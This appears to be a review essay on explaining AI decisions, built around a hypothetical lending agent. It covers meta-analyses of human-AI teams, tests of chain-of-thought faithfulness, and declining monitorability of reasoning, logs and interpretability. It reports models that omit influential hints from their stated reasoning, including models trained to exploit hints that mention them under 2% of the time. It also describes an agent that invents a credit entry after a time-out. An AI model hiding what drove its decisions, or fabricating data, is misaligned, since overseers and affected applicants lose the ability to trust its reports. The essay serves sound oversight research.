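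*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a recent fact-checking experiment in which participants saw a language model's verdict on a claim and how certain the model was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the uncertainty, and everyone could click to read two passages of evidence. The explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations.

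Much of the evidence on people who supervise automated equipment concerns displays. The National Academies committee cites a review of 15 studies that found significant benefits from showing operators what a system is doing. This can help people who have lost track of events because the machine has been doing the work. But the committee found that the displays tested in this field showed very different information, and it called for research into which kinds are most valuable.

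### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Two by the same team use Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average performance with AI − average performance in the comparison) / standard deviation

with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that the two averages are half a standard deviation apart. The team published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) before most experiments used generative AI, and followed it with *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI.

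| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results included | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (from 171 results) |
| Effect of including explanations | Not significant | Larger gains over people alone |

In both meta-analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The findings on explanations are harder to reconcile. In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations had a statistically significant association with larger gains (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. Experiments with explanations may also have used better models or more suitable tasks. The gains are measured against people without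 AI, so they do not isolate the effect of explaining an output.

For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers. An auditing model from another company checked 30 papers and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but no one has yet done a larger independent check.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. They suspected that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI system. Only 10 of the papers included conditions where participants found out the correct answer after each case.

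Human-AI teams that had explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the person and the AI system alone (g = −0.31). For teams that had both, the estimate was +0.30, but the range of plausible values included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so something else about the studies could explain the pattern. Bansal's participants received feedback and outperformed both the model and people alone, but they did equally well without explanations.

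A loan officer rarely gets such feedback, because even accepted applicants take months or years to repay. The lender could give quicker feedback on narrower questions, such as whether a disputed entry was a mistake.

### People subject to decisions

These experiments don't show whether an explanation helps a rejected applicant, because the participants were building models or using them to make decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists experiments on lending and pretrial detention, but those also test the person who makes the decision. The English students who protested about their exam results were objecting to a general rule, not using explanations of their own results.

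Unlike a loan officer, an applicant usually knows, or can find out from bank statements, whether they missed a payment. A letter that names both entries therefore lets them check those entries within minutes. The unfaithful debt letter would not point them to either entry.

Understanding a refusal, contesting it and changing it are separate outcomes, so an experiment would have to measure all three. The lender could send refused applicants different letters at random and ask them what would have led to acceptance. It could count how many applicants with a mistake on both files disputed both entries and then got the loan. It could also count how many applicants who really had missed payments paid off debts because they wrongly believed they would then qualify. Counting complaints alone would be misleading, because a confusing letter could produce many unfounded ones.

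The experiment would have to be large. If 3% of refused applicants had mistakes on both files, a thousand letters would reach only about 30 such applicants. The lender would also have to follow applicants for months to see what they did and whether they got the loan.

### What separates success from failure

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In their example, finding a way out of a maze can take a long time, but anyone can quickly trace a highlighted path and see whether it works. Most feature attributions don't allow this kind of check. For example, highlighting the word "delicious" in a review does not prove that the reviewer liked the beer.

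Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI system's output, the person and the system together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but it had also done better when people saw only the output and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the experiments when the results were already public, so independent judges who did not know the results would provide a stronger test.

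In the first study in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 340 people to choose between four possible exits from a maze, with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Half of them also saw the system's proposed path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. Seeing the path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 mazes.

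The researchers explain this in terms of effort. People can solve a small maze themselves, so an explanation saves them little work. A large maze takes much longer to solve, but tracing a path through it is still fairly easy. Each person saw only a few wrong answers for the large mazes, but the finding fits the theory and the researchers had predicted it. They had also predicted a benefit in the medium-sized mazes but found none.

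The table compares these experiments on two conditions. The two middle columns are judgements based on how each task worked, not measurements from the experiments.

| Experiment | Is checking much easier than solving? | Does the explanation expose errors? | Response to wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory heatmaps | Yes, workers can compare one area with a picture of a faultless product | Often, because the highlighted part looks normal | Workers overruled more |
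| Radiology heatmaps | Only partly, because the marked area still needs interpretation | Sometimes | Radiologists overruled fewer |
| Small mazes | No, both are easy | Yes, the path crosses a wall | No difference |
| Large mazes | Yes | Yes, the path crosses a wall | People accepted fewer |
| Beer reviews | No, people still have to read the review | Rarely | People became less accurate |
| Logic questions | No, people still have to work through the argument | Rarely, because wrong answers had supporting arguments too | People became less accurate |

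A hard task therefore does not guarantee that an explanation will be useful. The logic questions were hard, but the researchers had written an argument for every possible answer with the same tone and level of detail, so a person could not identify a wrong answer from how its argument sounded.

An explanation can also expose errors by including evidence against the output. Bansal's team tested this by also highlighting words that supported the second most likely answer. In a pilot study, this reduced the harm from wrong outputs, but also the benefit of correct ones. In the main experiment, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between highlighting support for the top answer alone and highlighting support for the top two.

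Expertise also matters, though its effect varies. In one experiment cited in the 2024 meta-analysis, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI system with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the same researchers used fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task may be better at deciding when to trust the AI system. Across the meta-analysis, teams outperformed both members when people were better than the AI system (g = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, teams did worse than it did alone (g = −0.54).

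Experience with machine learning is less clearly helpful. In the 2020 survey, more experienced data scientists were less inclined to deploy a model with nonsensical explanations. But in the 2024 experiment, prior experience did not stop practitioners from settling for plausible answers. The radiologists' results also show that experts can accept more wrong outputs when given an explanation. Expertise probably helps most when the explanation gives an expert something specific to check.

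If the lender linked each missed payment to the original entry, an officer could check in a minute whether the records were correct. No explanation would let the officer verify the prediction itself, because it concerns whether someone will repay.

### Better decisions or more confidence?

Apart from the factory experiment, the best argument for explanations is that people have used them to find real faults. Engineers in Bhatt and colleagues' study discovered that their cheek detector relied on the mouth, and readable models helped Rudin's team correct errors in electricity-grid data. LIME's inventors used it to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background. These cases show that explanations can reveal faults, but nobody counted the faults they failed to reveal.

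Practitioners also value explanations. In interviews cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, clinical professionals considered them essential for trust, particularly when they disagreed with the AI system. Most respondents in Moshkovitz and colleagues' small survey said that explanations had helped them. These reports are weak evidence that explanations improve decisions, because the data scientists in the 2020 study were also confident in their understanding but missed most of the planted problems.

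Some studies find that people shown explanations accept more AI outputs whether or not the outputs are correct, which suggests that explanations mainly raise confidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several such studies, two of them from 2025. It adds that some measures against over-reliance, such as making people think before they see the advice, reduce it without making reliance more appropriate. People may just become more likely to reject advice, including correct advice.

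Greater confidence cannot explain the factory result, because workers with heatmaps rejected more of the wrong outputs. It fits the radiology result better, although those radiologists still became more accurate overall. Whether such a trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A lender might tolerate a few more bad loans if it also made many more good decisions, but a hospital might not accept more missed tumours to reduce false alarms.

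### Results from older models

Some of the negative results come from tests of outdated AI systems. Bansal's team used RoBERTa, an early language model that answered only 65% of the logic questions correctly, about as many as people did. Far more capable models have since replaced it and can write their own arguments, so people might respond differently to their explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also tested older image networks, but the difficulty with unknown cues does not depend on the age of the network.

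The findings on SHAP are less dated because SHAP is still a standard method for tabular data, although newer interfaces may present its results more clearly. The maze experiment depends even less on the state of AI because the researchers simulated both the advice and the explanations.

Newer systems can give people something to check that older feature attributions did not, such as a source to read or a calculation to repeat. This might explain why *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains with explanations while the earlier meta-analysis did not, but neither analysis tested this. The fact-checking experiment more directly supports the idea that people benefit from having something to check, since participants used the evidence to question the explanation.

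## Can language models and AI agents explain what they do?

Feature attribution suits the loan model because the model has three inputs and one output. But the lender could give the whole job to an AI agent built on a language model. The agent would fetch the two credit files, read the applicant's bank statements, run the loan model and write the letter.

For one applicant, the first file shows a missed payment and the statements show high debt. The request for the second file times out, but the agent enters a missed payment there anyway. The loan model returns 0.8, the agent refuses the loan, and the letter advises the applicant to clear both files. If the second file is actually clean, the refusal is still correct, because the score is 0.8 either way. But the advice is wrong, because clearing the first file alone would lower the score to 0.3. The Shapley values are still 0.25, 0.25 and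 0.2, so they don't show that the request timed out.

### Why scores for inputs are not enough

Attribution also works poorly on the language model inside the agent. It gives a score to each token, the word fragment that language models process, and a year of bank statements may contain thousands of tokens, too many scores for a person to read. Scoring larger units, such as sentences, helps. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a second language model used explanations to predict how a question-answering model would respond to changed questions. Among the attributions, those that named the most influential sentence helped most. Rewriting attributions as fluent prose did not necessarily make them more useful.

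The output is also a problem because a plan or a program has no single score to divide among the inputs. An engineer has to choose one, such as the probability of a particular tool call. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Features to Actions* that with an agent, the question becomes why it took a particular action at that point, given the other actions available and everything it had seen so far.

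The experiments used two sets of agent tasks, one involving airline customer service. SHAP and LIME could show which general kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run. A language model that checked each run's log against a list of possible violations did better. For example, it found that agents had lost track of the current state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. This correlation does not establish that losing track caused the failures.

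Some researchers are adapting attribution to agents. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) ranks the parts of a whole run, such as user messages, tool results and stored memories, by how much they contributed to a behaviour. For the lender's agent, a good ranking would put the time-out message near the top.

Engineers now have three other sources of explanation for these systems.

| Source | Audiences it can serve | Main tests |
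|---|---|---|
| The model's stated reasons | Developers looking for leads; operators and people subject to decisions, if the reasons pass the tests | Change an input and see whether the reasons mention it; predict new outputs from the reasons |
| Records of the agent's steps and tool calls | Integrators, auditors and accident investigators; users, through a summary | Compare each statement with the record; rerun the task with one step changed |
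| Analysis of the model's internals | Model developers, and specialist auditors with access to the internals | Switch off a proposed feature or pathway and see whether the behaviour changes |

### Do the stated reasons mention what mattered?

A language model can give reasons in its chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer, or in a self-explanation, which is the account it gives to a user, often after answering. Both can be useful, but the model produces them in the same way as any other text, and neither is a direct record of its computation.

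The most common test plants a cue in the input. An engineer first asks a question without the cue, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the answer switches to the hinted one, the hint almost certainly mattered, so faithful reasons should mention it:

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose reasons mention the hint's influence) / (all answers that switched to the hint)

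To test a model that assesses loan applications, a lender could add the note "The branch manager expects a refusal" to an application. If the decision changes to a refusal but the model's reasoning mentions only the applicant's debt, the reasoning has left out the note that changed the decision.

*CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model had answered correctly and hints that point to wrong answers, so a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to correct an earlier mistake. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model can pick the hinted multiple-choice option by chance. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026), so engineers should repeat each version of a question several times.

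*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write a long chain of thought before answering. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The reasoning acknowledged influential hints in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. In earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

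How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. They acknowledged a user's suggested answer in 53.9% of cases, but a hint that they had given the same answer earlier in only 35.5%. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Part of the variation comes from the measurement, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A team should therefore publish its classifier along with its result.

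A model's final answer may leave out what it wrote in its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 hint-influenced cases for words that referred to the hint. In 55.4% of them, these words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. These figures are a good reason not to treat a final answer as a summary of the reasoning, but they are not directly comparable with Young's because a keyword shows only that the text mentioned the hint.

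Another test is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the chain of thought and one that bypasses it. Earlier researchers tested for the bypass by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the model probably did not need that text to reach it.

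### Can people predict the model from its reasons?

The hint test covers only influences that researchers think to plant. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test becomes less informative as newer models stop following hints. The models in Young's study still followed them, and hints changed the answer in about 29% of the runs that contained one.

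Mayne and colleagues instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. The observer sees the model's first answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the new answer, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

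If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made observers less accurate.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions gave a short description of a person, such as a patient, an employee or a bank customer, similar to the data a lender might have. In each pair, the changed question was a real case from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids the strange inputs that are a problem in deletion tests. The observers were five other language models.

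Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to gains of 11% to 37%. The gain varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had found similar variation between datasets and between models in an earlier generation. The gains were limited partly because models answer inconsistently. For one model with a gain of 35.6%, even a perfect observer could have reached only 77.8%.

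Despite the average gain of 30%, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. An applicant could therefore still receive a misleading letter. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

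Another limit is that the observers were language models, and people may read explanations differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with both human users and language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. Neither study tested whether observers could predict a long chain of actions.

### Does a model know more about itself than an observer does?

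If a model had special access to its own workings, its explanations would be more useful than an outsider's guess. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations produced a gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger in all five model families. The advantage appeared even in a family whose models do not write a chain of thought, so private reasoning text cannot fully explain it.

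Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and only this one involved training, so both results may be correct. Even where an advantage exists, it is small. Most of what makes a self-explanation useful seems to be available to any capable model that sees the same input and answer.

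### Is written reasoning engineering evidence?

Researchers disagree about how far engineers can rely on a model's chain of thought. Baker and colleagues, as summarised by Young, argue that written reasoning can be highly informative for monitoring even if it does not perfectly match the model's computation. The keyword counts support them, because most of the hints that influenced an answer were at least mentioned in the reasoning. Someone who read only the answers would have missed most of these mentions.

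Suppose the lender's agent had written, "The second file timed out, so I will assume a missed payment." A developer who read this would have found the fault in seconds and could have confirmed it from the log, even if the rest of the agent's reasoning was inaccurate.

The absence of a reason from a model's chain of thought is much weaker evidence of how it decided than the presence of one. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where following hints earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints more often, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful chains of thought without planting any cues. If the agent's reasoning never mentions the applicant's postcode, the lender still has to test whether changing the postcode changes the decision.

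Written reasoning may leave out less when the task is harder. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's tendency to write its reasoning down from its need to do so. A model that needs intermediate steps to solve a task has to put them somewhere, so its written reasoning is more likely to include them. Most faithfulness tests use short questions that a model might answer without writing anything, so they may underestimate how useful written reasoning is as an explanation on long tasks. They may also overestimate its usefulness for future models, which will need to write less.

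Training can make a model's explanations more or less faithful. *CRoS* rewards a model when its answer depends on its reasoning, and reports that this makes the reasoning more faithful. Mayne and colleagues examined successive versions of one open model and found signs that its explanations became more faithful late in training.

OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to use for monitoring as models improve. In March 2026, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little ability to control their written reasoning. In November, its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that ability. Models that are better at predicting text also tend to reason better without writing anything down. OpenAI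 calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested unreleased models and reached a similar conclusion. Its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

A faithfulness result may not hold after the model changes, so a team that measured an acknowledgement rate of 80% has to measure it again when the supplier updates the model. And if the team trains a model to write reasoning that reviewers like, it can no longer treat such reasoning as independent evidence of good behaviour.

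### Logs of what an agent did

An agent's log, or execution trace, records the messages it received, the tools it called and the results that came back. Unlike stated reasons, most of the log does not depend on the model's description of its own behaviour. For example, the software around the agent can record a time-out even if the agent's output omits it. Accident investigators rely on records for the same reason, and EASA's objectives for aircraft already require them.

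A raw log is too long for most users, and a language model's summary of it may be wrong. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, describe a way to produce a summary that someone can check. Their software breaks the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent acted as if a requirement was settled, and what evidence the log contains for this. It separates outside evidence, such as a tool's result, from text the agent produced. Every requirement marked as settled must point to a log entry. The software then uses this structured report to write a short account for the user.

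In the lender's case, one requirement is to establish whether the second file shows a missed payment. The agent ran the loan model as if it had established this, but the log contains no outside evidence, only a time-out and the value the agent entered. The method would probably label this "self grounded", which it counts as consistent with the evidence. That is reasonable for something the agent can work out itself, such as a sum, but not for a fact about the applicant. The lender should require outside evidence for every entry from a credit file.

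Vineis and colleagues tested the method on two sets of tasks and three agent designs. People and language models both rated the method's accounts as more faithful and more complete than those from a language model that was only asked to explain the log. The method does not judge whether the agent's final answer was correct, and an accurate account of what happened may still not explain why it happened.

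Finding the cause of a failure from a log is hard. Researchers usually measure how well a method does this with two scores, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines for systems where several agents work together. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the method identifies the agent responsible, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step that decided the failure.

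| Method, in *FALAT* (2026) | Right step, short machine-generated runs | Right step, hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 reading the log | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT, which traces dependencies between steps | 46.0% | 29.1% |

FALAT's best version named the right agent in 68.0% and 73.0% of these runs, so it was much better at identifying which agent failed than when the failure happened. Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model and newer models may do better, though *FALAT* reports that a larger model alone does not reliably solve the problem.

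What the log records also matters. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which methods improved by up to 76.5% when they had the agents' full inputs and context instead of only their outputs. The paper also distinguishes the origin of a failure from its first visible sign. In the lender's case, the origin is the time-out, the first visible sign is the invented value, and the final symptom is bad advice in a letter. A log of only the agent's messages might contain the letter but not the time-out or the invented value.

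The strongest test of an explanation from a log is to repair the suspected step and run the task again. The lender could replace the time-out with a clean credit file and leave everything else the same. If the letter then tells the applicant to clear only the first file, the time-out probably caused the bad advice. The agent may behave differently on each run, so the lender has to run both versions many times and compare how often each produces the bad advice.

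### Looking inside the model

Analysis of a model's internals could in principle reveal influences that appear in neither the log nor the stated reasons. Inside a language model, each token becomes a long list of numbers called an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild each activation x from a few items in a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ aᵢ·dᵢ

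Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in the activations, and aᵢ is the strength of that direction for this token. Training penalises the use of many directions at once, so most strengths are zero. Researchers call the directions features, meaning patterns inside the model rather than columns of input data. They look at the texts that activate a feature most and name it accordingly, for example "late payments". A circuit is a proposal about which internal parts work together to produce a behaviour and how they pass information to one another.

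A name is only a hypothesis. A feature may be active whenever a text discusses late payments without having any effect on the decision. To test for an effect, an engineer subtracts aᵢ·dᵢ from the activation, which switches the feature off, and runs the rest of the model:

effect = rate of the behaviour normally − rate with the feature off

If switching off the feature stops the refusals, the feature contributed to them. The engineer should also switch off randomly chosen features of similar strength, in case any damage of that size would have stopped the refusals. For a circuit, switching it off should remove the behaviour, and switching off everything else should preserve it. These two tests correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a rationale.

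These tests have the same weaknesses as tests that delete parts of an input. If the model has one pathway for each credit file and either is enough for a refusal, switching off one does not change the decision, as with A and B in the loan model. Switching off a large part of a network, like deleting most of an input, can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that inspect a model's internals help explain behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. They built an automated investigator that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that generates random numbers, stating the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. The code named the function's two inputs "max" and "min", although the function could return numbers above "max".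 When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 runs.

The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 answered them either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of one of three tools that read activations. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

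The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. One tool's output explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word, because an investigator could look for a concept that was active inside the model but absent from the conversation. Ordinary behaviour usually has its cause in the conversation itself, so no such concept stands out.

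This is strong evidence against reading a list of active features as an explanation, but not against switching features off. The researchers banned such interventions because using them would have come too close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. Their own investigator, which edits prompts and needs no access to the model's internals, costs about $1 to $2 per case. It is the more practical method for causes that an engineer can change in the prompt. Internal analysis is more valuable for questions that no prompt edit can clearly settle, but its answers to those questions are hard to check.

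Few engineering teams can use these methods, because suppliers of the most capable models do not usually share the internals. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that 19% of recent explainability papers study internal computations, so the tools may improve, but for now they are mainly for the people who build the models.

### What a team can record and claim today

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that every explanation of an agent come packaged with the evidence it relies on and the results of checks. The lender could build such a package from the following records.

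| What the team records | A claim that it supports |
|---|---|
| Every instruction, message, tool call, result and error, with times and the versions of the model and tools | "The agent took these steps in this order, and had this information at each one." |
| The log entry behind each fact in a letter | "This missed payment comes from the first credit file, which the agent retrieved at 10:42." |
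| Repeated runs with one input or step changed | "With a clean first file and nothing else changed, the agent approved the loan in all 30 runs." |
| The model's written reasoning, marked as complete or as a supplier's summary | "The model wrote this text before it called the tool." |
| Results of hint and prediction tests on the lender's own cases | "When a manager's note changed the decision, the reasoning mentioned the note in 70% of cases." |

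The figures are illustrative. The log also has to include what the agent could have done, such as which tools it could use, because an auditor may want to know why the agent did not request the second file again. The log will contain personal data, so it needs the same limits on access and storage as the lender's other decision records.

Each claim is narrower than "the agent refused the loan because of the missed payments". The lender needs the repeated runs to support that statement, because neither a log nor a chain of thought establishes what the agent would have done without the missed payments. The number of runs also limits the claim, since a fault that occurs in 10% of runs has about a 4% chance of never appearing in 30 runs.

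The lender can also reduce what the agent has to explain. If the loan model remains a separate tool that makes the decision, the reasons for a refusal follow from its formula, and the agent only supplies three values. The tool can reject any value that comes without a retrieved credit file or statement. With that check, the time-out would have stopped the application and sent it to a loan officer, and the applicant would not have received the wrong advice.
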